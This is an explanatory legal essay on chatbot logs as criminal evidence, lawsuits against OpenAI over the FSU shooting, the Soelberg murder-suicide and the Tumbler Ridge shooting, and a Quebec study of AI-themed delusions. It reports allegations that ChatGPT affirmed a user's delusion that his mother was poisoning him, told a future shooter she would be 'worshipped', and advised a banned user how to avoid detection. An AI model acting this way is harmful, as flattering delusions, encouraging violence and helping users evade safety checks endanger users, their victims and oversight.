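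The Washington Legal Foundation lists several questions the ruling did not decide, including what happens when a lawyer uses AI to prepare a case, or when the tool is private and its maker promises confidentiality. Bloomberg Government's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege's Fragility in AI Era* (2026) argues that the reasoning still applies to some business services if employees who are not lawyers use them for legal questions. That follows if the decisive point is that a chatbot is not a lawyer, since a better privacy policy would not change that. Other courts are free to disagree with Rakoff.

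The lawyer's privilege would have been irrelevant for Rinderknecht, Dadig and the teenager in Acton, because none of the messages that prosecutors cited was a request for help with a legal defence. The psychotherapist's privilege is more relevant, since Dadig described ChatGPT as his therapist. Federal courts have recognised that privilege since 1996 for confidential conversations with a licensed psychotherapist during treatment. It has limits, and therapists in many states must or may warn others about a dangerous patient. But Rakoff wrote, quoting a law professor, that every recognised privilege requires "a trusting human relationship", and he held that no such relationship can exist with a program like Claude. On that reasoning, prosecutors can read a jury what a man tells a chatbot about his violent thoughts, even though he could usually keep the same conversation with a psychotherapist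 out of a federal trial.

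## Whether the chatbot's maker shares the blame: three attacks and OpenAI

OpenAI was not a party to the prosecutions of Rinderknecht, Dadig or Zhou. Survivors, bereaved families and the State of Florida now argue that the company shares the blame for three attacks by other ChatGPT users: a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, a murder and suicide in Connecticut that August, and a school shooting in British Columbia in February 2026. OpenAI denies that it is liable for what its users did. No court appears to have decided yet whether any of these claims can go to trial, so most of what the public knows about ChatGPT's part in the attacks comes from allegations by the plaintiffs, who chose which replies to quote.

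### Florida State University: practical questions

Florida prosecutors have charged Phoenix Ikner with killing two people and injuring six at Florida State University on 17 April 2025. He was still awaiting trial a year later, according to The Floridian's *James Uthmeier Claims OpenAI, ChatGPT Aided FSU Mass Shooter* (2026). His lawyers do not seem to have announced an insanity defence or any other defence based on his mental state.

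Ikner's ChatGPT records became public in April 2026. WPTV reported that in the hours before the shooting he asked about suicide and about when the student union was busiest. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, says Ikner also asked about weapons and ammunition, and that ChatGPT answered. Practical questions like these usually help the prosecution. The messages about suicide would not excuse a murder, but they could help the defence a little if prosecutors seek the death penalty, because Florida law treats extreme mental or emotional disturbance as a mitigating factor.

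Uthmeier opened an inquiry into OpenAI in early April 2026 and added a criminal investigation on 21 April. According to Central Florida Public Media (2026), prosecutors had told him that if a person had been on the other end of the screen, "we would be charging them with murder". His office demanded OpenAI's policies and training materials since March 2024 on users' threats and on reporting crimes to the police. There is no sign so far of charges against the company. Michigan Public reported that OpenAI's spokeswoman said in a written statement to NPR that ChatGPT "is not responsible for this terrible crime". She also said that OpenAI gave police information about the account after the shooting.

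Florida also sued OpenAI on 1 June. The Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) accuses the company of deceptive and unfair trade practices and of creating a public nuisance, and seeks to hold its chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. It alleges, among other things, that OpenAI's false claims about safety led to ChatGPT aiding mass shooters. This suit should be easier to win than a criminal case. To prove deception, the state mainly has to compare what OpenAI told the public about ChatGPT with how ChatGPT behaved, and the shooting is only one of its examples.

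Victims have also sued, and at least three of their suits are before a federal court in Florida. One plaintiff is the widow of a man who died in the attack. Reese Gourley, a survivor, has sued OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*).

### Stein-Erik Soelberg: two estates and one delusion

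Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology executive, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, in their home in Old Greenwich, Connecticut, and then killed himself. No criminal court will examine his state of mind, but two civil courts may. Adams's executor, a bank, sued in San Francisco on 11 December 2025, naming Altman and OpenAI's business partner Microsoft among the defendants, according to Courthouse News' *Bank sues OpenAI over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT conversations* (2025). Soelberg's estate sued OpenAI in a federal court in California on 29 December.

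The bank alleges that ChatGPT supported Soelberg's beliefs that his printer was spying on him, that his mother was watching him, and that she and a friend had tried to poison him through his car's vents. The chatbot also told him that he was a target because of his divine powers. "They're not just watching you," it wrote, according to Fortune (2025). "They're terrified of what happens if you succeed." He and the chatbot professed love for each other, and it told him he had "awakened" it into consciousness.

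Soelberg's estate quotes similar replies, in which ChatGPT assured him he was "not crazy" and called his vigilance "fully justified", according to 860 AM The Answer's *Murderer’s estate blames talks with ChatGPT for his crime*. The estate also alleges that the chatbot told him to trust nobody but itself (Futurism's *Disturbing Messages Show ChatGPT Encouraging a Murder, Lawsuit Alleges*).

Sarai's replies approved of Chail's plan to kill, whereas the conversations Soelberg made public contain no discussion of killing his mother or himself. ChatGPT allegedly contributed by agreeing that his mother was his enemy. That may be more dangerous than praising a plan, because a request to approve a killing is obviously one to refuse, while a worried question about a printer looks harmless unless the program, or somebody reading the log, detects the belief behind it.

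Soelberg's estate argues that ChatGPT "foreseeably reinforced" his delusions, according to *ChatGPT Reinforced Delusions, Led To Murder-Suicide, Man's Estate Says* (Mealey's, 2026). Someone who makes an existing danger worse can be liable for the result, so the plaintiffs do not have to prove that ChatGPT made him psychotic. They do have to show that the replies strengthened or elaborated his beliefs, and that he would probably not have killed his mother without them. The second point is harder to show because people with persecutory delusions sometimes attacked relatives long before chatbots existed, and those attacks are difficult to predict even for a psychiatrist who knows the patient.

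A complete log could show whether ChatGPT first suggested that his mother was involved in the poisoning. That would be far stronger evidence than a reply agreeing with something he had believed for months. The bank says OpenAI has refused to hand over the full history. The missing conversations may contain worse replies or repeated advice to see a doctor.

American courts are reluctant to compensate people, or their heirs, for the consequences of their own serious crimes, which is a problem for Soelberg's estate but not for his mother's. His estate can argue that he was not responsible. Connecticut uses a version of the substantial capacity test, and because Soelberg thought his mother was poisoning him, he may have been unable to appreciate that killing her was wrong. But the more severe the estate shows his illness was, the more easily OpenAI can argue that the illness alone explains the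 killing.

### What OpenAI's staff knew about the Tumbler Ridge shooter

On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18, killed her mother and 11-year-old brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She then killed six people at the local secondary school and wounded 27 before killing herself. OpenAI had banned her account in June 2025 because she had described scenes of gun violence. Its staff debated whether to alert the police, and the company decided against it. She opened a second account. In April 2026 Altman published a letter in a local newspaper saying he was "deeply sorry" that OpenAI had not told the police about her first account, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026).

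Nothing made public so far suggests that anyone at OpenAI read Soelberg's or Ikner's messages before the killings, but employees had read some of Van Rootselaar's eight months before the attack. Survivors and bereaved families therefore say the company made a "conscious decision" not to warn the authorities. Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* (2026) reports 37 claims by September. The British Columbia government sued in October.

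For months the public could not read the conversations the plaintiffs relied on. OpenAI wanted them sealed, citing the Canadian police investigation, British Columbia's privacy law and the Stored Communications Act, a US statute that limits when companies may disclose users' messages. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected all three reasons on 3 December. Neither the police nor any other public body in British Columbia had asked for secrecy, and the province wanted the material released. She allowed the parties to black out only specific guidance on making weapons and references to other people. The parties are still arguing over the complete logs.

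Corley also found that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act applies to ChatGPT. If later courts agree, the company will have fewer legal restrictions to cite as reasons for not reporting a user. Even if the Act does apply, its emergency exception would have allowed OpenAI to tell the police about an immediate danger.

The plaintiffs filed their amended complaint publicly on 8 December. They say that ChatGPT engaged with Van Rootselaar's fantasies of mass violence for more than a year. According to ABC News' *ChatGPT helped school shooter avoid detection as she plotted mass killing* (2026), they accuse it of several kinds of help:

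- writing an imaginary news story and encyclopedia entry based on her wish to kill
- giving advice about firearms and help with a weapon part
- telling her that she would be "infamous" and "worshipped" if she killed enough people
- explaining how to avoid detection, after she said that OpenAI had closed her previous account for violent content
- answering a question about the timing of school shootings on the day of the attack

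If the quotations are accurate, the remark about being "worshipped" is encouragement as clear as anything Sarai wrote to Chail. The advice on avoiding detection is worse for OpenAI because the company's main protective step had been to ban her, and she then allegedly told its own chatbot about the ban and got its help evading the checks that had led to it.

The plaintiffs also allege that a specialist team at OpenAI, including people trained in threat assessment and counterterrorism, urged the company to report the first account to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. Its user had told ChatGPT that she was a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, so the police would have known where to look for her. EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reports that the company allegedly rejected two recommendations to refer her. OpenAI says its reviewers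 did not identify "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for going to the police.

The plaintiffs attribute the decision to self-interest. They say that a report would have meant handing over logs in which ChatGPT coached a teenager through mass murder, and that executives feared for the company's value. This motive is an inference, and the quoted parts of the complaint cite no internal message to support it. An honest misreading of the threshold would also explain the decision. Internal emails could show which explanation is right, if the case reaches the exchange of evidence.

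OpenAI accuses the plaintiffs of quoting selectively. It says that ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. Both sides could be right, because ChatGPT may have refused those requests and still answered the ones the plaintiffs quote. The number of refusals also means little without the total number of requests she made. The refusals could weaken OpenAI's defence, since 1,800 refusals to one user are a lot of warnings that something was wrong. If they came from her second account, OpenAI would have to explain why they did not lead anyone to look at it.

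OpenAI has a better answer to the claim that its updates in autumn 2025 made violent material easier to get. It says that after a series of cautious replies, she complained about the new version, wrote that she would use another company's AI, and cut her use of ChatGPT by more than 90 per cent. If she did switch, some of what influenced her in the last months may be in another chatbot's logs, which neither side has quoted.

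### Why a chatbot cannot be an accomplice

American prosecutors have charged a woman in Washington state with conspiracy over the Tumbler Ridge attack. They say she chatted with Van Rootselaar for months, gave her advice, and agreed to livestream the shooting and not to call the police, even after hearing that Van Rootselaar had killed her own mother and brother. These are allegations, but they show how readily criminal law can be applied to a human confidant who does some of the things the plaintiffs accuse ChatGPT of doing.

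Several offences cover people who help or encourage someone else to commit a crime. Solicitation means asking or urging another person to commit a crime, and it is an offence even if that person refuses. Complicity means helping or encouraging someone who then commits or attempts the crime, and the helper is as guilty as that person. Conspiracy requires an agreement to commit a crime. All three also require a guilty mind. In Florida, for instance, someone who helps with a crime is guilty of it only if he intended it to happen.

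ChatGPT, like Sarai, cannot legally have an accomplice's intent, even though it can produce an accomplice's words. Adam Kunz, a former lawyer who studies cults, told McHugh (2026), in *When The AI Says To Kill*, that coercion also legally requires intent, which AI cannot have, at least for now. Even if a chatbot were found guilty, a court could not imprison or fine it.

Uthmeier's remark about charging a person with murder therefore assumes the difficult part, which is the person's knowledge and intent. A porter who told a student when the union was busiest would be an accomplice only if he understood what the student was planning and wanted to help. Prosecutors might infer this from several questions asked together, as Uthmeier's prosecutors apparently did, but when a chatbot gave the answers, there is no person whose knowledge and intent they could infer.

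Uthmeier accepts that ChatGPT is not a person, and says he is investigating whether the corporation is criminally culpable. A company can generally commit crimes only through people. In most American courts, it is guilty if an employee committed the offence in the course of his job and at least partly for the company's benefit. To treat OpenAI as Ikner's accomplice, prosecutors would have to find an employee who intended to help him, which is close to impossible if no employee knew he existed.

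Some offences do not require intent. Uthmeier said that his investigators would ask "who knew what, designed what, or should have done what", and the last of these sounds like negligence. Florida's manslaughter law covers deaths caused by "culpable negligence", which means a reckless disregard for human life and does not require a wish to kill. Companies have been guilty of similar crimes elsewhere. The power company PG&E pleaded guilty in 2020 to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter after its badly maintained equipment started a California wildfire. PG&E's equipment caused that fire directly, but the deaths at Florida State University also depended on a gunman's decision to shoot. A defence lawyer would say that his decision broke the chain of causation between ChatGPT's answers and the deaths.

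A 2017 Massachusetts case comes closer on that point. Michelle Carter was sentenced to 15 months for urging her boyfriend, by text and then by phone, to kill himself. The court convicted her of involuntary manslaughter, which requires recklessness, even though he carried out the act himself. Jay Edelson, a lawyer for the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs and the Adams estate, cites the case to argue that encouragement can make someone responsible for a death. But Carter knew whom she was talking to and what he was about to do. To convict OpenAI on similar reasoning, prosecutors would have to show that someone there knowingly took the risk that ChatGPT would say such things to users in danger.

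Internal warnings about sycophancy, or test results that executives ignored, would be the most useful evidence for that. This is presumably why Florida demanded policies and training materials as well as chat logs.

The evidence of knowledge is stronger in the Tumbler Ridge case, because employees had discussed this particular user. But knowing that someone is dangerous is different from intending to help her attack. The main accusation against OpenAI's leaders is that they did nothing, and failing to act is usually a crime only when the law imposes a duty to act. A criminal case about the decision not to call the police would therefore depend, like the civil suits, on whether OpenAI had a duty to warn anyone.

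### Whether OpenAI had a duty to warn

In American law, people generally have no duty to protect a stranger from someone else's crime, and most exceptions depend on a special relationship. The best-known exception comes from California, where OpenAI has its headquarters. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the state's supreme court held that a psychotherapist who knows, or should know, that a patient is seriously dangerous to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. Legislators later limited therapists' liability to cases in which the patient makes a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim.

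OpenAI argues that it does not have the "special duty to warn" that a psychotherapist has. There are good reasons to be cautious about extending that duty to chatbot makers. A therapist has training, sees a limited number of patients and can ask them questions. OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, many of whom write violent fiction or describe frightening thoughts that they will never act on. If a company were liable for every attack it failed to report, it would probably report far too many people. Police would get many reports they could not use, and some of the people most in need of help would stop talking about how they felt.

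These points are weaker when specialists have already picked out one user and recommended a referral. The plaintiffs are asking why OpenAI did not act on what its own experts had noticed. Under American law, someone who voluntarily takes on a protective task can also be liable for doing it carelessly, if the carelessness increases the danger or if others rely on the task being done. OpenAI scans conversations for threats and reports some users, as it did with Zhou, so the plaintiffs could argue that it had taken on such a task. But they may not be able to meet the conditions. The people of Tumbler Ridge did not know that OpenAI was watching, so they cannot have relied on it.

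A court that accepted this argument would also discourage companies from monitoring users' conversations, because a company that never examined them would be safer from lawsuits than one that employed a team to look for threats. Legislation could avoid this by requiring every company to monitor and report in the same way. Marple, a former OpenAI employee, believes that mandatory reporting laws are needed and blames "incompetence and greed" for the company's behaviour, according to Michigan Public (2026).

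OpenAI might also say that there was no identifiable victim. Zhou named the woman he threatened, while Van Rootselaar's messages, as the plaintiffs describe them, concern mass murder in general. But in a town as small as Tumbler Ridge, a threat against "the school" would identify a few hundred people quite precisely. The complete logs could show whether she made such a threat before the ban in June 2025, which is among the most important things to learn from them.

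Even if OpenAI had a duty to warn police, the plaintiffs must show that a warning would have made a difference. Police would have learned of a worrying teenager eight months before the attack. They might have removed guns from the home or arranged psychiatric care, or they might have visited once and found no grounds to act. OpenAI has already said that the case involves local policing, mental health treatment, firearms regulation and schools (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). It will probably argue that other institutions had better opportunities to stop her.

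OpenAI has a simpler defence in the Florida shooting. It says it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. If the revealing questions came only in the last hours before the attack, a human reviewer would have had little time to see them and call the police. The plaintiffs' better argument is that ChatGPT should have refused to answer some of the gunman's questions.

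Judge Rakoff denied privilege in the Heppner case partly on the ground that nobody can have a trusting human relationship with a program, which fits OpenAI's position. If courts also accept that OpenAI owes no therapist's duty, people who use ChatGPT as a therapist will not have a therapist's confidentiality, and OpenAI will not have a therapist's obligation to protect others when those users become dangerous. Both results follow from the view that a chatbot is not a professional. A legislature could still impose some of a therapist's obligations on a company that lets people use its product this way.

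### Facts, free speech and someone else's crime

OpenAI has asked the Florida court to dismiss three suits on the ground that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information (Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). This defence works best for ordinary facts, such as when a building is busy, which a student could learn by standing outside it. A company should not normally have to pay damages because a murderer used its map, since that liability would lead to worse maps for everyone else.

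The defence is weaker when a chatbot does more than provide facts. Edelson said of Van Rootselaar's conversations that this was "not someone typing into Google", according to Claims Journal (2026). Telling a teenager that people would worship her is not providing facts, and neither is agreeing with Soelberg that his mother was poisoning him, which was presumably false. A suit from April 2026 raises the same issue in a case without a killing. A woman alleges that GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, encouraged her former boyfriend's delusions and helped him write false clinical-style reports describing her as abusive and dangerous. He sent them to her family, colleagues and clients, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026). If that is right, he harassed her with text the chatbot itself produced, rather than by misusing accurate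 information.

OpenAI and other companies also say that the First Amendment protects what their models produce. The widow of the man killed in Florida has told the court that the amendment cannot shield OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. McHugh compares the dispute with a suit over a manual for contract killers that James Perry followed when he murdered three people in 1993. The victims' families sued the publisher, Paladin Press, for aiding and abetting, and it eventually settled.

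That case helps the plaintiffs less than it seems to. A federal appeals court let the families' suit proceed in 1997, but Paladin had conceded, for the purposes of that ruling, that it intended to assist criminals. OpenAI will not concede that. A chatbot is worse than the book in that it responds to a particular reader and can tell him he is right. But nobody at OpenAI chose the words that Soelberg read, whereas Paladin chose every word it sold, and in that respect the chatbot is better.

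The constitutional scholar Eugene Volokh has argued, in support of the companion chatbot company Character.AI, that the First Amendment protects the right to receive information as well as the right to provide it. On this view, it doesn't matter much that a chatbot has no rights, because its users do. Volokh worries that liability would interfere with people who have legitimate reasons to use the technology. His argument is persuasive for a novelist or a historian, but it would justify less protection for replies that encourage an identified user to commit a crime, since a human speaker can be liable for such encouragement if he intends the result.

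A judge rejected Character.AI's free-speech defence, and in January 2026 the company agreed to settle several suits, McHugh reports. Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Orlando made the ruling in May 2025, at an early stage of *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a 14-year-old's suicide. She said she was not prepared to treat the chatbot's output as speech at that point. Because of the settlement, no appeal court will review her decision. The ruling does not bind the judge hearing the Florida State University suits, who sits in a different federal district, but it is the closest thing either side has to a precedent.

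### Whether ChatGPT is a product

The plaintiffs would have an easier case if ChatGPT counted as a product. A manufacturer is liable for injuries caused by a defect in its product even if it took reasonable care, so the plaintiffs could avoid arguing about what OpenAI's staff knew. To prove a design defect, plaintiffs usually have to show that the product was more dangerous than an ordinary user would expect, or that a safer design was practicable. OpenAI told the Florida court that ChatGPT is neither a product nor defective.

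Some legal precedent supports that. In 1991 a federal appeals court refused to treat a book's contents as a product after readers relied on a mushroom encyclopedia and were poisoned. The court reasoned that ideas are unlike physical goods such as tyres. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, also rejects the idea that chatbots are defective products. Michigan Public quotes him as saying that it is often unclear what causes someone to commit an atrocity, and reports his worry that strict regulation could make chatbots less useful to people who need them. Lawyers for victims instead compare chatbots with cigarettes or badly made cars.

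In the Character.AI case, Judge Conway allowed the product liability claims to proceed only where they concerned defects in the app's design, not the ideas expressed in it. The distinction is sensible but will be hard to apply, because a chatbot's design affects almost all of its output.

Under Conway's approach, the Soelberg claims look strongest as product claims. His family can point to features that OpenAI chose, such as a tendency to agree and a memory that brings earlier beliefs into later conversations. Florida similarly alleges in its own suit that the memory feature let ChatGPT reinforce whatever users had told it and draw them into using it longer. If OpenAI knew it could have made a model that agreed less, a jury might find the design defective without relying much on any single reply.

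The Florida State University claims are weaker, because the alleged defect is that ChatGPT answered factual questions. The plaintiffs would need to show that a reasonably designed chatbot would have detected what the questions had in common and stopped answering. The Tumbler Ridge claims fall in between. The imaginary news story looks like expression, but letting a banned user return and tell the chatbot about her ban is a failure of safeguards.

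The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs may be unable to use this argument if their cases move to Canada. OpenAI asked in September for Canadian courts to hear them, because the witnesses and much of the evidence are in British Columbia, beyond the reach of a Californian court's orders (MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026)). The request seems reasonable, although the evidence about what OpenAI's staff knew is presumably in California, and the British Columbia government chose to sue there. The move would also help the company. The Supreme Court of Canada has capped damages for pain and suffering since 1978, and Canada's common-law provinces have no strict product liability, so the plaintiffs would have to prove negligence. It would then matter even more what OpenAI's specialists recommended in June 2025 and why its leaders overruled them.

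## Twenty-nine Quebec rulings on delusions about AI

The defendants described so far came to public attention because they attacked or threatened someone and a chatbot turned up in the evidence. Hudon and Pagé (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Centrality in Psychotic Delusions and Violence Risk in Forensic Psychiatry*, instead searched Quebec's legal database for people whose delusions involved AI, whether or not they had ever used a chatbot, and found 29 rulings. They concluded that AI can organise a delusion but does not appear to be a new cause of violence. The second claim may be right, but 29 rulings cannot establish it.

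### How a review board weighs risk

The outcomes in the study are orders that a Canadian review board can make after a court finds someone not criminally responsible. Quebec's board, the Commission d'examen des troubles mentaux du Québec, sits in panels of at least three, including a lawyer and a psychiatrist, and normally reviews each case every year, according to its guide. *Not a "Get Out of Jail Free Card"* explains that review boards do not try to punish or deter.

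The board can detain a person in hospital, discharge him with conditions or discharge him absolutely. Canada's Criminal Code requires the board to put public safety first, but also to consider his mental condition, reintegration into society and other needs. The board can restrict him only if he is a "significant threat", meaning he poses a risk of serious physical or psychological harm from criminal conduct, which need not be violent.

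In *Winko v. Director, Forensic Psychiatric Institute of British Columbia* (1999), the Supreme Court of Canada held that nobody has to prove that a person found not criminally responsible is safe. If the review board cannot positively conclude that the person is a significant threat, it must discharge them absolutely. Neither a tiny risk of grave harm nor a high risk of trivial harm is enough.

The board relies heavily on the hospital team treating the person. *Retrospective Review of the Criminal Code Review Board in Quebec* (Myszak, Leclair and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,721 of its rulings from 2023. The board followed the team's recommendation in 83.6 per cent of them, was stricter in 8.6 per cent and more lenient in 4.6 per cent. A ruling therefore tends to reflect what the team asked about and thought worth reporting. If nobody asked a patient whether he used a chatbot, the ruling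 probably won't mention one.

### How the researchers chose and sorted the rulings

Hudon and Pagé used the public database of the Société québécoise d'information juridique, which holds decisions from Quebec's courts and tribunals. They searched in French and English for terms such as "artificial intelligence", "delusions" and "Review Board", with no start date and an end date of 31 December 2025. A ruling qualified if it met three conditions:

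- the person had a diagnosed or alleged psychotic disorder
- the delusion explicitly involved AI, technological surveillance, algorithms or something related
- the court or tribunal discussed danger, detention, conditional discharge or compulsory treatment

They left out rulings that mentioned AI only in passing or gave too little detail to connect the delusion with the person's behaviour.

The second condition is broad. According to the article, every ruling referred explicitly to AI, but its category for AI as a persecutor also covers surveillance and implanted devices. Patients described both to psychiatrists long before ChatGPT, and some of these delusions may have been about technology in general.

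The researchers decided whether AI was central to each delusion. They counted it as central if it explained who was in control, why things happened or why the person acted as he did. One of their examples is "The AI is directing my actions". A belief that AI was monitoring someone did not count if it was one detail of a wider conspiracy. They judged AI to be central in 15 of the 29 rulings.

Many of the 15 central delusions took more than one form. In 11, the person believed that AI was persecuting them, and in 10, that it controlled their thoughts, behaviour or life. Six people claimed to have created AI or to have a unique understanding of it. In five rulings, the person believed that AI was giving them instructions.

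### What the rulings recorded

The table gives the study's figures for the two groups. The 95 per cent interval is the range of odds ratios reasonably compatible with the data. If the interval includes 1, the data are compatible with no difference between the groups.

| Recorded in the ruling | AI central (15) | AI not central (14) | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Violence towards others | 12 | 8 | 2.91 | 0.63 to 13.45 |
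| Direct attribution to the AI belief | 9 | 2 | 9.00 | 1.48 to 54.6 |
| Significant risk to public safety | 13 | 9 | 3.60 | 0.63 to 20.5 |
| Lack of insight | 13 | 8 | 4.89 | 0.79 to 30.1 |
| Treatment refusal | 9 | 4 | 3.75 | 0.74 to 18.9 |
| Substance use disorder | 10 | 7 | 2.00 | 0.42 to 9.46 |
| Earlier violence | 8 | 6 | 1.52 | 0.33 to 7.05 |

An odds ratio is the odds of something in one group divided by the odds in another. The odds are the number of cases in which it happened divided by the number in which it did not. Nine of the central rulings attributed the person's behaviour directly to the AI belief and six did not, so the odds were 9 ÷ 6, or 1.5. In the other group, two did and 12 did not, so the odds were 2 ÷ 12, or about 0.17. The odds ratio is therefore about 9.

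Attribution appeared in 60 per cent of the central rulings and 14 per cent of the others, so it was about four times as common in the central rulings, not nine times. The same calculation for violence gives 3.0, and the difference from the published 2.91 is too small to matter.

The interval for violence runs from 0.63 to 13.45, so the true odds of violence when AI is central to the delusion could be anywhere from about a third lower to 13 times as high. Hudon and Pagé acknowledge that the study could have detected only a large effect and that its negative results are inconclusive. The study provides little evidence either way on whether such delusions are especially dangerous.

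Some of the published counts also conflict. One table records a significant risk to public safety in 13 central rulings and 9 others, while another gives 11 and 7. The overall totals for insight, treatment refusal and substance use differ from the group figures by two to four rulings, which is a lot in a sample of 29.

The article also reports seven findings of no significant risk but only four absolute discharges, although the law requires an absolute discharge when a person found not criminally responsible is not a significant threat. The other three cases may have involved people unfit to stand trial, who cannot receive an absolute discharge, or the researchers may have used "risk" more loosely than the Criminal Code does.

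### Whether AI organised the delusions

The best statistical support for the idea that AI organises a delusion is the odds ratio of 9 for attribution, but some of that association comes from the definitions. The researchers could classify AI as central because it justified the person's behaviour, and they recorded a direct attribution when a ruling connected the AI belief with that behaviour. The case of a man who said he hit someone because an AI ordered him to would tend to count on both measures.

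The result also depends on very few cases. The researchers used Fisher's exact test, whose usual two-sided version gives a p-value of about 0.02 for these counts, rather than the published 0.01. Moving just one of the nine attributed central cases to the other group would raise the p-value to about 0.06, above the conventional cut-off of 0.05.

One debatable classification could easily have made that difference. Hudon and Pagé read ambiguous rulings twice and tied their decisions to passages in the text, but they did not measure how often two people would classify the same ruling the same way. When they judged how central AI was to a delusion, they also knew whether the person had been violent. A better design would have had one person classify the delusion from a copy of the ruling with the violence removed.

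The descriptions of the delusions are more convincing than the odds ratio. If someone believes that AI created the world, controls his thoughts and has given him a mission, AI plainly organises his beliefs. This does not show that AI made him ill, since he might otherwise have built a similar system around God or the secret police.

### Whether AI is a new cause of violence

All 29 people had delusions involving AI. The study compares those whose delusions centred on AI with those whose delusions involved it less centrally. It cannot show whether AI delusions lead to more violence than other delusions, because it has no comparison group of similar patients whose delusions did not involve AI.

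Myszak and colleagues found assault charges in about 80 per cent of the 2023 rulings and violence towards others during the previous year in 41 per cent. Hudon and Pagé found violence in 69 per cent of the 29 rulings, which is not obviously unusual for people before the board. The comparison is rough because the measures differ. Hudon and Pagé define violence as any aggressive behaviour towards others in the record, and at one point they also include a tribunal's finding that a person was dangerous.

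The sample may contain unusually severe cases. Fifteen of the 29 rulings, or 52 per cent, continued the person's detention. The Tribunal administratif du Québec (2025), to which the board belongs, reported that 690 of the 2,205 people under the board's responsibility, or 31 per cent, were detained on 31 March 2025. AI delusions might make the board more cautious, but it is at least as likely that rulings describe a delusion in detail when the person is very ill or has acted on it. The database also holds only some of the board's decisions. A patient who has delusions about AI but takes his medication and harms nobody is much less likely to appear in the study.

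Hudon and Pagé say that AI's central role was not "independently" associated with violence, which suggests that they adjusted for other factors such as drug use. They ran regression models to do this, but the article gives no adjusted odds ratios. It reports a pseudo-R² of 0.001, so the model explained almost nothing. The raw counts for AI's role and violence alone would give about 0.05, and adding more factors cannot lower that figure, so it is unclear what the model contained.

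The article's explanation of its results also fits poorly with its conclusion. Hudon and Pagé suggest that a delusion organised around AI may go with poor insight and refusal of treatment, which raise the risk of violence. If the AI belief makes a patient refuse medication and refusing it makes him violent, the belief has contributed indirectly to the violence. Alternatively, a more severe illness could produce both the elaborate delusion and the poor insight. Rulings that describe patients at a single hearing cannot separate these possibilities, and Hudon and Pagé say that their model does not establish causes.

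According to Hudon and Pagé, tribunals that imposed restrictions rarely named AI in their reasons as the main cause of violence. The tribunals pointed instead to continuing symptoms, poor insight, missed treatment, drug use, past violence, impulsiveness and unstable living conditions. In several cases where AI was central but there had been no violence, the person took his medication, had more insight and cooperated with his carers, and the tribunal noted that he was stable.

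Those reasons show what tribunals found useful in assessing future danger, but they are poor evidence of what caused earlier violence. By the time of a review, a court has already decided whether the person was responsible for the offence. The board has to judge what he may do next, and it can usually learn more about that from whether he takes his medication than from the theme of his delusion.

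The article's practical advice is therefore sounder than its claim about causes. Hudon and Pagé want boards to concentrate on insight, treatment, substance use and past behaviour, and not to treat a delusion as more dangerous because it sounds new. The larger studies of psychosis they cite support this. The 29 rulings give no reason to detain a patient for longer because he believes that an AI, rather than the devil, controls him, though a panel may find the belief about AI more alarming.

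### Delusions about AI and delusions reinforced by a chatbot

A person can have a delusion about AI without talking to a chatbot. He may, for example, conclude from a film or the news that an AI controls him through an implant. A chatbot can also reinforce a delusion that has nothing to do with AI. Soelberg believed that his mother was poisoning him, and ChatGPT allegedly agreed. A Quebec ruling that described only that belief would not have qualified for the study, even though the chatbot's replies are central to the lawsuits over his mother's death.

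Whittemore's case shows how easily a delusion about AI can be confused with a delusion that a chatbot reinforced. A researcher could reasonably count his belief that his wife was part machine as a delusion about AI, but there is no good evidence that ChatGPT reinforced it. Chail's delusion, by contrast, directly involved his chatbot.

Hudon and Stip (2025) considered conversations with chatbots in an earlier article on "AI psychosis", and clinical case reports describe some of these conversations directly. The Quebec study mentions the subject in its introduction, but it does not include chatbot use among its variables and describes no ruling in which the person had used a chatbot. The five central rulings in which AI gave instructions are perhaps the most likely to have involved one, but those instructions could equally have come from a hallucinated voice that the person took to be a machine.

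The article gives no dates for the individual rulings either, so some may be older than ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022.

Neither OpenAI nor the families suing it could therefore use the study to show whether ChatGPT's replies contribute to violence. Its odds ratio of 9 concerns the beliefs described in the rulings, not what any chatbot told the person.

The dataset published with the article identifies the 29 rulings, so another researcher could check them for any mention of a chatbot. The lack of a mention would not prove that no chatbot was involved, because the treating team may never have asked about one.

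## Clinical evidence that chatbots reinforce delusions

An expert who tells a court that a chatbot worsened a defendant's illness needs evidence of how chatbots affect users, and the Quebec rulings contain none. Psychiatrists have only recently begun to publish such evidence. In an August 2023 editorial, the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested that chatbots might be risky for people prone to delusions. His suggestion came from a "gut feeling" after trying ChatGPT and similar programs, according to Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*. Users and their relatives then wrote to him with accounts that seemed to fit. He became "quite certain" that the relationship was causal, but called his opinion "quite uninteresting" until somebody had tested it.

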